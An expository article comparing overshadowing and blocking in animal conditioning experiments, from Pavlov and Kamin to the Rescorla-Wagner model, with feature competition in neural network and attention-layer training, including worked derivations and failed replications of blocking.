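# Overshadowing and blocking in animal learning as models of feature competition in neural network training

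## Cue competition in animals and feature competition in networks

Psychologists use the term "cue competition" for effects in which an animal learns less about a signal, or responds to it less, because another signal accompanied it during training. The best-known examples are overshadowing and blocking. Similarly, when several features of the training data each predict the right answer, an artificial neural network often learns to depend on one of them and makes little use of the rest.

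A rat repeatedly hears a noise followed by a brief electric shock, until the noise alone frightens it. The experimenter then presents a light together with the noise, still followed by the shock. After several such pairings, the light alone hardly disturbs the rat, even though the shock has followed it every time. Similarly, an image classifier, a network that assigns labels to pictures, might be trained on photographs that show every cow on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier can label every training picture correctly using the ground alone, while the animal's shape has almost no effect on its output. It may then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

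The rat had learned about the noise before the light was introduced, whereas the classifier was trained on ground and shape together from the first picture.

### The vocabulary of conditioning

Conditioning is learning that one event, the cue, signals another, the outcome, such as food or shock. Associative strength, written V, is how strongly a cue by itself leads the learner to expect the outcome. Experimenters cannot observe V directly, so they estimate it with a test in which they present the cue on its own, usually without the outcome, and measure what the animal does. Cues also differ in salience, which is how readily an animal learns about them, regardless of how well they predict the outcome. For example, a loud noise is more salient than a faint one.

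Repeatedly presenting a cue without its outcome, a procedure called extinction, weakens the response to the cue. Two or more cues presented together form a compound.

### Overshadowing in Pavlov's laboratory

Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, described experiments in which his co-workers gave a dog two stimuli at once, followed them with food or acid, and then measured how much saliva each stimulus produced alone. One pair was a touch on the skin and cold at 0°C. The touch alone produced saliva but the cold alone did not, however often the pair had preceded the acid. The cold could easily become an effective cue if it was trained separately.

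Pavlov used pairs of sounds to trace the effect to relative strength. A whistle and a tone that seemed equally loud to the human ear each produced 19 drops of saliva in a minute when tested separately. When the same whistle was paired with a weaker tone, the whistle produced seven drops in half a minute and the tone produced one.

Comparing two cues inside one dog leaves a gap, because a weak tone might draw little saliva after any training. The modern design closes it with a second group:

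| Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing | Light and noise together, then shock | Noise alone |
| Control | Noise alone, then shock | Noise alone |

Overshadowing is weaker responding in the first group than in the second.

In another of Pavlov's experiments, the dog learned each cue separately before the two were presented as a compound, and no overshadowing appeared. The stronger cue did not remove the weaker cue's existing connection. In other experiments, his co-workers extinguished the stronger cue alone while continuing to reward the compound. The compound kept its full effect, so the apparently useless weaker cue must have been contributing something. Pavlov took this as a sign that the weaker cue had mattered all along, but the dog may have learned about it only during the continued rewarded trials.

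### Kamin's blocking experiments

Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, had reported blocking by 1964, according to a master's thesis from the same university (Theodor, 1965). Kamin presented the main results in two 1967 symposium papers, published in 1968 and 1969.

*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) measures fear in rats by its effect on how they press a bar for food. Hungry rats first learned to press the bar at a steady rate for food pellets. Then, four times in each daily two-hour session, a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. The cue was an 80-decibel noise, an overhead light in an otherwise dark chamber, or both. The food schedule continued during the cue, but frightened rats stopped pressing.

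Kamin expressed this as a suppression ratio, B/(A + B), where A is the number of presses in the three minutes before the cue and B is the number during it. A rat that presses 20 times before the cue and 20 times during it scores 0.5, which means no fear. A rat that presses 38 times before and twice during scores 0.05, and one that stops completely scores 0. Lower ratios therefore mean stronger learning.

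The central experiment compared four groups, each tested with the light alone:

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Median ratio to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Noise then shock, 16 trials | Noise and light then shock, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Compound only | None | Noise and light then shock, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Reversed order | Noise and light then shock, 8 trials | Noise then shock, 16 trials | 0.25 |
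| Noise only | Noise then shock, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |

The compound-only rats had the same eight pairings of light and shock as the blocked rats, and they showed almost complete fear of the light. Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014), in *Selectivity in associative learning*, point out that this kind of control is useful because it already includes any overshadowing by the noise, so the remaining difference between the groups comes from the earlier training with the noise. The reversed-order group addresses the possibility that the blocked rats feared the light less simply because they had received more shocks. The reversed-order rats received just as many shocks, yet they feared the light more than the blocked rats did, even though they had last seen it four days earlier.

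The noise-only rats had never seen the light before the test. They scored 0.44 because any new light slightly interrupts bar pressing. On this measure, the blocked rats, which had received eight pairings of light with shock, were no different from rats that had received none.

Kamin's companion paper, *"Attention-Like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, reports the same pattern with the light and noise swapped. Four first-phase trials with the noise, too few to produce full fear, gave partial blocking, with a ratio of 0.26. Tripling the compound trials to 24 did not overcome full blocking. Extinguishing fear of the noise removed blocking when done before the compound phase, but not when done afterwards.

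Louder noises blocked the light more, but Kamin did not attribute this to loudness itself, because the rats had also learned more about the louder noises by the end of the first phase. Comparisons of strong and weak features in a network are confounded in the same way.

#### Did the rats notice the light?

Kamin's own data showed that the rats noticed the light when it was added to the noise, which ruled out his first guess that the noise held their attention too firmly for them to notice it. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 on the first compound trial, meaning that the rats pressed a little more before that trial's shock could have taught them anything.

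A more sensitive test showed that the blocked rats had learned a little about the light. At the end of the experiment, Kamin gave them four pairings of light and shock and measured how quickly they came to fear the light. Their median ratio over those trials was 0.28, against 0.38 for rats new to the light. Another group, which had seen the light on only one compound trial instead of eight, also scored 0.28. The rats therefore seem to have learned what they did about the light on the first compound trial.

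This led Kamin to propose that an animal learns from an outcome only when the outcome surprises it. By the second phase the noise already predicts the shock, so the light is redundant. If Kamin was right, changing the shock when the light is introduced should allow rats to learn about the light, and it did. Rats whose shock rose from 1 to 4 milliamperes when the light was added scored 0.14 to the light. Rats that received the stronger shock in both phases scored 0.36, so the strength of the shock alone could not explain the recovery. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built an equation around prediction error, the difference between the outcome that occurs and the outcome predicted from all the cues present.

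One result is harder to explain by surprise. Kamin trained rats to fear the noise and then alternated two kinds of trial, noise with light followed by shock and noise alone followed by nothing. Only the light distinguished the two. Rats without the earlier noise training learned the difference and feared the light, with a ratio of 0.13. The pretrained rats showed no sign of learning it in 16 trials, although the shock they expected after the noise failed to come about half the time, which should have surprised them. Sixteen trials may have been too few, but the earlier training delayed learning even though the light was not redundant here.

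#### Overshadowing as a race

Kamin also studied overshadowing in the same apparatus. After eight trials with a compound of the light and a faint 50-decibel noise, the ratios were 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. After 16 trials with an 80-decibel noise, rats feared both cues but feared the light more.

According to one older explanation, the effect arises during the test, because the faint noise alone is so unlike the compound that the rat fails to respond to it. Kamin objected that the loud and faint noises already had different effects during training. Rats learned faster from the light with the loud noise than from either cue alone, but adding the faint noise to the light did not speed up learning.

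Kamin's own explanation was that rats learn about the stronger cue, the light, first, and once the light predicts the shock, it blocks learning about the noise, all within a single phase. He tested this with a 4-milliampere shock, under which rats learn about faint and strong cues almost equally fast. Overshadowing disappeared, even between the light and the 50-decibel noise. At least in these groups, physical intensity had therefore mattered only because it affected the speed of learning. The British psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh re-examined the role of cue intensity in rat experiments in the 1970s.

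Boddez and colleagues list reports of blocking in snails, honeybees, goldfish, rats and humans, although some later laboratories have failed to reproduce the effect.

### Relative validity

In blocking and overshadowing, both cues predict the outcome perfectly when they appear. In 1968, Allan Wagner and colleagues asked what happens to a mediocre cue, X, when the cues presented with it predict the outcome more or less well. X was present on every trial, and food followed on half of them. In one group, a second cue, A, accompanied X on all the rewarded trials and a third cue, B, on all the unrewarded ones, so A and B predicted exactly when food would come. In the other group, food followed on half of the AX trials and half of the BX trials, so no cue was a better predictor than X.

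X had the same relation to food in both groups, but animals responded to it much less when A and B were informative. Psychologists call this the relative validity effect. It rules out any account in which an animal tallies how often each cue goes with the outcome, one cue at a time. It also suggests that a feature's correlation with the target in a dataset may be a poor guide to how much a trained network will use that feature.

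### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A feature is a property of the input that the network can represent and use to produce its output. In an image, green ground and the outline of a cow are both features. In a language model, a feature may be the topic of a question or an instruction at the top of the prompt.

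Training uses a target, which is the output the developers want for each example, and a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from that target. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more examples.

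Large language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset or reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers supply the target responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

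In this respect, a model being fine-tuned is more like the pretrained rat than the naive one. When fine-tuning begins, some features already influence the model's output, and some of these may already predict the new targets well.

### The proposed mapping

The comparison between the two fields rests on a translation of terms. Some of it is nearly exact and some is loose:

| Conditioning | Network training | Where the fit is loose |
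|---|---|---|
| Cue | Input feature or prompt element | An experimenter chooses the cues; a network's features are partly a product of training |
| Outcome | Training target or reward | A target can be a whole page of text, far richer than a shock |
| Associative strength, V | How far the feature alone moves the output towards the target | A feature's effect can depend on the other features present |
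| Salience | How readily the network learns the feature | There is no single counterpart to loudness |
| Trial | Training example | One weight update usually averages over many examples |
| Phase | Training stage | Pretraining covers vastly more than one cue and one outcome |
| Test with the cue alone | Evaluation on inputs that contain the feature without its competitor | Such inputs may look unlike anything in training |
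| Control group | A second model trained without the competing feature or the earlier stage | Repeating pretraining is often too expensive |

Under this translation, the cow classifier is an example of overshadowing. To test for blocking, a developer would first train a classifier on pictures in which only the ground predicts the label, then on pictures that also include the animals. The developer would then compare how much this classifier relies on shape with how much a network trained only on the second set does.

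The analogy is harder still to apply to reinforcement learning, because the learner's own behaviour determines which examples it meets. The same is true of animals searching for food, and they sometimes show no cue competition. *Learning About Environmental Geometry*, by Miller and Shettleworth, discusses rats looking for food in one corner of a rectangular enclosure. A marker identified the correct corner, while the enclosure's shape only narrowed the choice to that corner and the one diagonally opposite. If cue competition had occurred, rats that had already learned to use the marker would have learned little about the shape, but once the marker was gone they used the shape as well as control rats did.

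In Miller and Shettleworth's model, the cues compete, but the marker also draws the rat to the corner with food. The rat therefore finds food on more than half its visits to corners of the correct shape, and these extra pairings of shape and food offset the competition. A language model in reinforcement learning also generates its own experience. A feature it already uses could lead it to produce more rewarded responses, which would give a second feature more chances to coincide with reward.

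It is still unclear whether animals and networks are alike in the result of competition, its mechanism, or both. The results are alike if a competing feature, or an earlier training stage, reduces the use of another feature relative to a proper control, but the mechanisms are alike only if the reduction has the same cause. Even for animals the cause is disputed. Boddez and colleagues distinguish effects on what an animal encodes, what it retains and what it expresses at the test. Kamin restored learning about the light by changing the shock when the light was introduced, and a developer who hopes for a similar remedy in fine-tuning needs the cause, as well as the effect, to be the same in networks.

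## The error-correction rule shared by conditioning theory and gradient descent

Kamin's proposal about surprise doesn't specify how much an animal learns from an outcome or how that learning is divided among several cues on one trial. In *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, Rescorla and Wagner (1972) answered both questions with one equation. Engineers were already using nearly the same equation to train simple networks.

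The equation gives the change in strength, after a single trial, of each cue i that was present:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

- ΔVᵢ is the change in the associative strength of cue i.
- αᵢ is the salience of cue i, between 0 and 1.
- β is a rate that depends on the outcome, also between 0 and 1.
- λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. It might be 1 for a certain shock, and it is 0 when no shock comes.
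- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.

The bracketed term is the prediction error, and the product αᵢβ is the cue's learning rate. The strengths of cues absent from the trial do not change.

For one cue with a learning rate of 0.3, strength rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.51 and then 0.657, because each trial closes 30% of the remaining gap. If the shock then stops, λ drops to 0, the error becomes negative and the strength falls, which is called extinction.

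Earlier models of conditioning computed each cue's error from that cue's strength alone. In those models, the light in Kamin's second phase would start with an error of 1, whatever the rat had learned about the noise. Rescorla and Wagner instead computed the error from the summed strengths of all the cues present. The noise already predicts the shock, so the error is close to 0 and the light gains almost no strength.

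The sum also accounts for other results of Kamin's. A stronger shock raises λ, which creates a new error when the light is introduced, so the light gains some associative strength. Extinguishing fear of the noise before the compound phase returns the error to 1 and removes blocking. Extinguishing it afterwards doesn't change the light's associative strength, because the light is absent from those trials.

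### Deriving overshadowing

For example, a strong cue might have a learning rate of 0.4 and a weak cue a learning rate of 0.1. Both start with an associative strength of zero, λ is 1, and the cues always appear together.

| Trial | Error at the start of the trial | Strong cue afterwards | Weak cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
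| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

On every trial, the same error updates the strengths of both cues, so their gains stay in a ratio of four to one. Learning stops when the two strengths add up to 1, with the strong cue at 0.8 and the weak cue at 0.2. In general, cues that start from zero divide λ in proportion to their learning rates.

Trained alone, either cue would reach 1. The strong cue would pass 0.9 after five trials and the weak cue after 22. The weak cue's low learning rate therefore only slows its learning when it is trained alone, but leaves it permanently weak when it is trained with the strong cue. The strong cue also ends lower in joint training, at 0.8. Competition has no effect on the first trial, when the weak cue gains 0.1 with or without the strong cue.

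The equation explains overshadowing without the separate stages of Kamin's race account, because the strong cue uses up the shared error while the weak cue is still gaining strength. It also offers another possible explanation for Kamin's finding that overshadowing disappeared under a 4-milliampere shock. If the stronger shock made λ four times as large, the weak cue would end at 0.8, as high as the strong cue had been under the milder shock. Bar pressing cannot fall below zero, so rats might stop pressing during either cue even though the cues' strengths still differed.

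### Deriving the blocking index

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, gives a formula for the size of the blocking effect. The formula is for a first cue A and an added cue B with the same learning rate, written α from here on, and with λ set to 1.

In the first phase, A appears alone. Each trial multiplies the error by (1 − α), so after p trials the remaining error is (1 − α)^p.

In the second phase, A and B appear together and each gains α times the error, so the error is multiplied by 1 − 2α on each trial. Because the two cues gain equally, B ends with half of the error left at the start of the phase, given enough compound trials. For the blocked learner, that is (1 − α)^p/2. A control learner with no training on A starts the phase with an error of 1, so its B ends at 1/2.

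The blocking index is one minus the ratio of these two responses:

blocking index = 1 − (1 − α)^p

With α = 0.3 and p = 8, the remaining error is 0.7^8, or 0.058. B ends at 0.029 in the blocked learner and at 0.5 in the control, so the index is 0.942. A single first-phase trial would give an index of 0.3, and four would give 0.76.

The formula does not include the number of compound trials, because stopping the second phase early reduces B by the same proportion in both learners and leaves the ratio unchanged. Kamin's results with a short first phase and with a long compound phase roughly fit this pattern.

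### The same equation in engineering

In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published what is now called the delta rule, a procedure for training a single artificial neuron. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987), Sutton and Barto recall pointing out in 1981 that the Rescorla-Wagner model was "nearly identical" to this rule.

The delta rule is gradient descent on squared error for a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get its output. The loss is half the squared difference between target and output:

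loss = ½(target − output)²

The gradient for the weight wᵢ is −xᵢ(target − output). With a learning rate η that sets the size of the step, gradient descent changes the weight as follows:

Δwᵢ = ηxᵢ(target − output)

Let xᵢ be 1 when cue i is present and 0 when it is absent. The output is then the sum of the weights of the cues present. If we treat the weights as associative strengths and the target as λ, the gradient descent update is the Rescorla-Wagner equation with the same learning rate for every cue.

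Conditioning theory assumed that animals learn from a summed error, whereas in gradient descent the summed error follows from the loss, which compares the target with the model's whole output. Once some features produce the right output, the gradient for all the others is zero. This is exact for a linear model with squared error, but cross-entropy loss and additional layers change the details.

By 1995, equivalence to the Rescorla-Wagner model had become a benchmark for neural network models of learning, as Miller, Barnet and Grahame noted in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. However, Dawson (2008) showed that the model and the perceptron, an early single-layer network, can predict different results for conditioning experiments even though they are formally equivalent in what they compute. Dawson attributes this to differences between their algorithms.

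Cues can also compete without the exact delta rule. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) simulated a network of neurons that send signals back to one another. Each neuron adjusts its connections according to the difference between the firing caused by the outcome and the firing predicted from the cue. The network shows blocking and overshadowing.

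#### A case where the equation needs unequal rates

Wagner's relative validity experiment is a harder test for networks. In that experiment, animals responded less to cue X, which was present on every trial, when the accompanying cues A and B predicted exactly when food would come.

Suppose all three cues have the same salience. Every change to A or B comes with an equal change to X, so X's strength always equals the sum of A's and B's. When A and B are informative, A and X must add to 1, and B and X must add to 0. The only solution is A = 2/3, B = −1/3 and X = 1/3. When A and B are uninformative, each pair settles around 0.5 if the animal learns as fast from food as from its absence. That puts A and B at 1/6 each and X again at 1/3.

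The equation therefore yields Wagner's result only if β is larger for food than for no food. If β is twice as large for food, the total strength of each uninformative pair settles around 2/3 and the strength of X rises to 0.44, compared with 0.33 in the informative group. Plain gradient descent on squared error uses the same rate for every target, so a linear network would depend on X equally in both conditions. Such a network would still show blocking and overshadowing, but not the relative validity effect.

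### Two meanings of salience

In the Rescorla-Wagner model, each cue has its own learning rate, α. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all the weights, so the difference between a strong and a weak feature must have another source. One possible source is the size of the input.

A feature's magnitude, xᵢ, multiplies the update to its weight, Δwᵢ, and multiplies the weight again when the model computes its output. The feature's contribution to the output, wᵢxᵢ, therefore changes by ηxᵢ² times the error. With the same error and learning rate, the contribution of a feature with magnitude 2 changes four times as much as that of a feature with magnitude 1. Qiao likewise equates a cue's salience with the learning rate times the square of the cue's magnitude.

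Magnitudes of 2 and 1 thus act like learning rates in a 4:1 ratio, and the contributions again end at 0.8 and 0.2. The weights end at 0.4 and 0.2, so someone who inspected only the weights would underestimate how much the first feature dominates.

The two kinds of salience also differ at test, because a learning rate affects the model only during training, while a magnitude affects the output whenever the model receives the input. If the first feature has magnitude 1 at test instead of 2, its contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.4 even though no weight has changed. A developer who tests features at different magnitudes than in training may mistake the resulting change for a difference in learning.

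### Why the order of training matters

When a noise and a light always occur together, the error is zero exactly when their weights add up to 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy this, as do 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. These solutions all have the same loss, so which one training finds depends on the initial weights and how training updates them.

Each update on the compound changes both weights by the same amount. If both start at zero, they stop at 0.5 each. If the noise starts at 0.942, its weight after eight first-phase trials, and the light starts at 0, they stop at 0.971 and 0.029. Training stops at the first pair of weights it reaches that gives zero error, and a more even pair would not lower the loss.

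This is an instance of a general result. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) states that when gradient descent on a linear model with squared error reaches zero error, it ends at the solution closest to its starting weights. This holds for any step sizes that reach zero error, and also when training uses random subsets of the examples. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) obtains the same result for infinitely small steps. A fine-tuned linear model would therefore stay as close to its earlier weights as fitting the new data allows.

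Which solution counts as "closest" depends on the training method. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that gradient descent with rescaled steps might reach a different solution. Separate learning rates for each cue rescale the steps in this way. Rates of 0.4 and 0.1 lead to weights of 0.8 and 0.2, although weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are closer to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares two ways of writing the same linear model, one with ordinary weights and one in which each weight is the square of another number. Both versions give the same loss for any given set of weights, but training follows a different path in each and reaches a different solution.

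Under the equation, the order of Kamin's phases affects the result. If compound training comes first, it brings the noise and the light to an associative strength of 0.5 each. Training with the noise alone then raises the noise to 1 and leaves the light at 0.5. As the equation predicts, Kamin's reversed-order rats feared the light more than the blocked rats did. They also feared it less than the compound-only rats did, which the equation does not predict, although the delay before the reversed-order rats were tested might explain it.

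After the reversed phases, the model's output for the compound is 1.5, so it no longer fits the examples from its first phase. If the trainer shuffles both kinds of trial together, only strengths of 1 for the noise and 0 for the light fit all the trials. Early in shuffled training, the light gains some strength, then loses it as the noise comes to predict the shock by itself. In a linear model, mixing old data into fine-tuning can therefore remove reliance on a redundant feature that training in separate stages would have left in place.

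### An exact case inside a language model's prompt

Language models can also learn associations from a prompt without any change to their weights. If a prompt pairs made-up words with colours, a model can often give the right colour when one of the words appears again. It relies on attention layers, which carry information from earlier parts of the prompt to later ones.

An attention layer turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into several lists of numbers. One list, the key k, is used to look up the information held in another, the value v. Softmax attention, the standard kind, stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and averages the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the current token. Linear attention instead compresses the earlier tokens into a single table of numbers, S, which serves as its memory.

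DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that updates its memory as follows:

new S = S + βk(v − kS)

Here kS is the value that the memory already returns for this key, and v − kS is the difference between the actual value and that prediction. The update adds the difference back into the memory under the key k, at a rate β that the layer computes for each token. (In full matrix notation, the k outside the bracket is a column and the k inside it a row.)

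Qiao proves that DeltaNet's update rule is the Rescorla-Wagner equation term for term. The key corresponds to the set of cues present, the value to the outcome, the memory to the associative strengths, and β to the product of cue salience and the outcome's learning rate. DeltaNet extends the equation only by making the outcome a list of numbers instead of one, and the equation applies to each number separately.

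Qiao's result describes how a trained network stores associations while it reads a prompt, without changing its weights. Qiao explicitly excludes the gradient descent that trained the network, so the result cannot show, for example, whether pretraining blocks the learning of a feature during fine-tuning.

#### Blocking in trained models

The simplest form of linear attention adds every key and value to the memory without subtracting a prediction. Psychologists would call this a contiguity rule, because it strengthens a link whenever two events occur together. Its blocking index is exactly zero, and it also produces almost no overshadowing. In one of Qiao's simulations, where one cue had three times the magnitude of the other, compound training under the contiguity rule left the weaker cue with 0.990 of the strength it reached alone, compared with 0.135 under the delta rule.

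Those results come from applying the update rules to hand-made cues. A trained network computes its own keys and values, which might undo the effect. Qiao therefore trained small models with one or two attention layers to recall random pairs from a prompt. The training data included no conditioning experiments.

Qiao then gave them prompts with four pairings of A and an outcome U, followed by four pairings of A and B together with U. To test B, the prompt combined it with G, a cue that had signaled a different outcome, W. The output should be a mixture of U and W if the model had learned about B, but mostly W if A had blocked B. Qiao calls this a summation test and turns the shift toward W into an index, where zero means no blocking.

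The one-layer models gave these results, along with those of a second test described below:

| Type of attention | What the memory stores | Summation blocking | Old link left after re-pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | The prediction error | 0.259 | 0.065 |
| Contiguity rule | Every pair in full | 0.020 | 0.689 |
| Softmax | Every token | 0.006 | 0.676 |

Only DeltaNet showed substantial blocking. Two-layer models gave nearly the same averages, 0.253 for DeltaNet and 0.021 for the contiguity rule, but varied more between training runs.

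Two further results support the derivation more directly. After one and two first-phase trials, blocking was 0.664 and 0.899 of its level after four trials. The formula predicts 0.698 and 0.914 at the rates these models had learned. Lengthening the compound phase from four trials to seven left the index almost unchanged, at 0.257.

The formula is much worse at predicting the size of the effect. At the trained models' learning rates, it predicts a blocking index of about 0.96, but the index in the attention layer's memory was only 0.47. Most of this gap occurs because DeltaNet rescales every key to the same length, so the key for A and B together is not the sum of their separate keys. At the model's final output, the index fell further, to 0.08. This figure exaggerates the drop because it measures only the output's direction, and a weakened association can still point in the right direction.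 Qiao concludes that the conditioning rule predicts which layers show blocking and how it changes with training, but not its exact size.

The re-pairing test presented a cue five times with one outcome, then five times with another. DeltaNet almost completely overwrote the first association. The contiguity and softmax models retained about two thirds of it, so in those models late corrections in a prompt would blend with the earlier information instead of replacing it.

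#### Backward blocking separates two kinds of error correction

Backward blocking reverses the phases, so the learner first sees A and B together with the outcome, then A alone with the outcome. We can ask whether a learning rule predicts that the second phase, which omits B, will reduce the response to B, and separately whether animals show this reduction.

DeltaNet makes one correction per token and then discards the example. In Qiao's analysis, its response to B stays at 0.500 through the second phase if A and B have unrelated keys. If the keys overlap, the response to B rises because some of what the memory learns about A carries over to B. MesaNet, another type of attention layer, refits all the pairs so far by least squares each time a new one arrives, and its response to B falls from 0.500 to 0.000.

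Both layers reduce the same squared error, and both show ordinary blocking. They differ in whether the training trials come in separate phases or are shuffled together. A least-squares fit to all the trials has to account for both the compound and A alone, which it can do only by giving B zero weight. Ordinary blocking is therefore weak evidence that a learner follows the one-step rule.

#### Larger models

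Some large language models contain error-correcting layers. Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, which also lets the whole memory fade at each step, and Kimi Linear uses a related design. If the memory retains 90% of its content per step, the predicted blocking index for α = 0.3 and eight first-phase trials falls from 0.71 after one compound trial to 0.16 after sixteen, because the fading weakens A and lets B keep learning. Both models also include softmax layers, which showed no blocking in the small experiments. Qiao did not test these full-scale models.

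### A looser use of the rule

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, apply the Rescorla-Wagner equation to how language models weigh useful and harmful material in the same prompt. They gave models questions with twenty passages, some of which contained fake news, hate speech, private data or false statements. The first few bad passages caused most of the decline in answer quality. Adding one piece of fake news to twenty accurate passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23%.

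In Wang and colleagues' version, V is the probability that the model bases its answer on a given type of passage. These probabilities add up to 1, and λ is also 1, so the original equation would give an error of zero from the start and V would never change. Wang and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the strengths of the competing passages by a factor γ that differs from 1. A type of passage then gains influence in proportion to 1 − V, so rare material gains the most from each additional passage.

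The resulting curve resembles the models' behaviour, but many processes with diminishing returns would produce a similar curve, so this is only weak evidence that the models correct a summed prediction error.

The group's remedy, Rescorla-Wagner steering, fine-tunes a model to judge each passage before answering and adds training examples in which only a few passages are bad. The method does not depend on the equation being right. The best model's answers improved by 39.8% on average across different mixtures.

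## Where the error-correction rule fails for animals

The Rescorla-Wagner equation accounts for most of what Kamin found in rats, but other experiments with animals and people contradict it. Several laboratories have used designs like Kamin's and found no blocking. In other experiments, animals learn about a cue when the equation predicts they will not, or one cue helps learning about another. A network that follows the equation exactly should therefore differ from animals in these cases.

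### Fifteen experiments without blocking

In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) reported fifteen experiments with 299 mice and rats, none of which produced a statistically significant blocking effect. They had only wanted a reliable procedure for studying how blocking works in the brain.

| Experiments | Animals | Outcome | Measure of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
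| 1–4 | 87 mice | Shock | Fewer nose pokes for food |
| 5–6 | 48 rats | Shock | Fewer lever presses for sugar water |
| 7–10 | 32 rats | Shock | Fewer lever presses for water |
| 11–14 | 72 rats | Sugar pellets | More visits to the food tray |
| 15 | 60 rats | Food pellets | More visits to the food tray |

In each experiment, the blocking group first learned that cue A predicted the outcome, while the control group learned the same about a different cue, B. Both groups then received A and X together, paired with the outcome, and were tested with X alone. Kamin's control rats were trained only on the compound, so they received fewer shocks than the blocked rats. Training the control group with B removes that difference.

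In their last experiment, Maes and colleagues exactly repeated a published one. They registered the plan in advance and used enough rats to have a better than 90% chance of detecting the original effect. The blocking group had clearly learned more about A than the control group, but neither group responded to X.

Maes and colleagues pooled the results using a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The pooled value was 0.13, meaning the data were nearly eight times as probable without blocking as with it. When they added the eleven blocking effects from their own earlier studies, the factor rose above 100 in favour of blocking. The effect therefore seems real but hard to produce reliably.

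Maes and colleagues suspect that poor control groups have made blocking look more reliable than it is. For example, some experimenters reward A but not B in the first phase, then reward both AX and BY, and compare X with Y. If animals respond less to X than to Y, the reason may be that A blocked X, or that B had become a weak competitor and responding to Y increased. A network experiment can have the same flaw. If the first phase gives B a negative weight, Y needs an unusually large weight to bring the output up to the target.

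### Do similar cues block each other less?

Soto (2018), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, argued that most of the fifteen failures were to be expected. In ten of them, A and X were both sounds. According to several newer models, which develop an idea from Pearce's configural model, animals treat two similar cues presented together partly as a new whole. What the animal learned about A then carries over only partly to the compound, so the outcome is still somewhat surprising and the animal can learn about X. In three more experiments, the control animals hardly responded to X, so blocking could not have reduced responding below that level. The other two failures, both in mice, remain unexplained.

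In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* (2018), Maes and colleagues doubted that single-sense cues explained the failures, because many experiments that did find blocking, including some of their own, had also used such cues. The newer models predict a complete absence of blocking only if animals treat the compound of A and X as almost entirely new. Two of those models predict that responding would then drop when X is first added to A. Of the five single-sense experiments with usable training data, only two showed a drop, and neither drop was statistically significant.

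They also calculated how unlikely the failures were. Each of the ten same-sense experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the size reported in similar studies, so the chance that all ten would miss it is at most 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But this calculation depends on published effect sizes, which are probably too large if researchers tend not to publish their failures.

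Evidence for blocking in insects is mixed. *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, a modelling study of the fruit fly brain, attributes weak blocking in insects to the use of similar cues. It cites strong blocking in locusts when the cues came from different senses. However, Maes and colleagues cite experiments with bees in which the similarity of the cues made little difference to blocking.

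Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, sided with Soto and also objected that Maes and colleagues averaged responses over several test trials without the outcome, whereas Kamin used only the first. Extinction over those trials would bring the two groups closer together. But Seraganian also describes pigeons that showed blocking whether or not the two cues came from the same sense. None of these papers cites a rodent experiment that varied only the similarity of the cues, which would be needed to settle the question.

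For a linear network, we can work out the effect of similarity exactly. Suppose the network represents A and X as two lists of numbers with the same magnitude. Let s be their similarity, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. Once the network has fully learned that A predicts an outcome of 1, it already gives a response of s to X, which it has never seen. When A and X first appear together, it predicts 1 + s, which is too much. Training on the compound removes the excess and leaves the response to X at s/2. In a control network trained only on the compound, that response is 1/2, which gives:

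blocking index = 1 − s

Two features with a similarity of 0.6 would therefore give an index of only 0.4. This agrees with Soto's prediction, but here the index is low because the network also learns something about X in the first phase. Developers can measure the similarity between two features inside a network, so they could test this directly.

### Training beyond full performance

Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, trained mice to expect a sugar pellet after a light. One group had 80 trials with the light and another had 200, but by the end of this training the two groups visited the food tray about equally often during the light. Both groups then received the light and a noise together, followed by a pellet. But only the mice with 200 light trials later responded less to the noise than control mice did.

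When Sanderson and colleagues swapped the cues, the noise blocked the light after either 80 or 200 trials. They suggest that noises are more salient to mice, or that mice approach the food tray more readily when they hear a noise. Soto used their result to explain the two remaining failures, in which a light should have blocked a tone.

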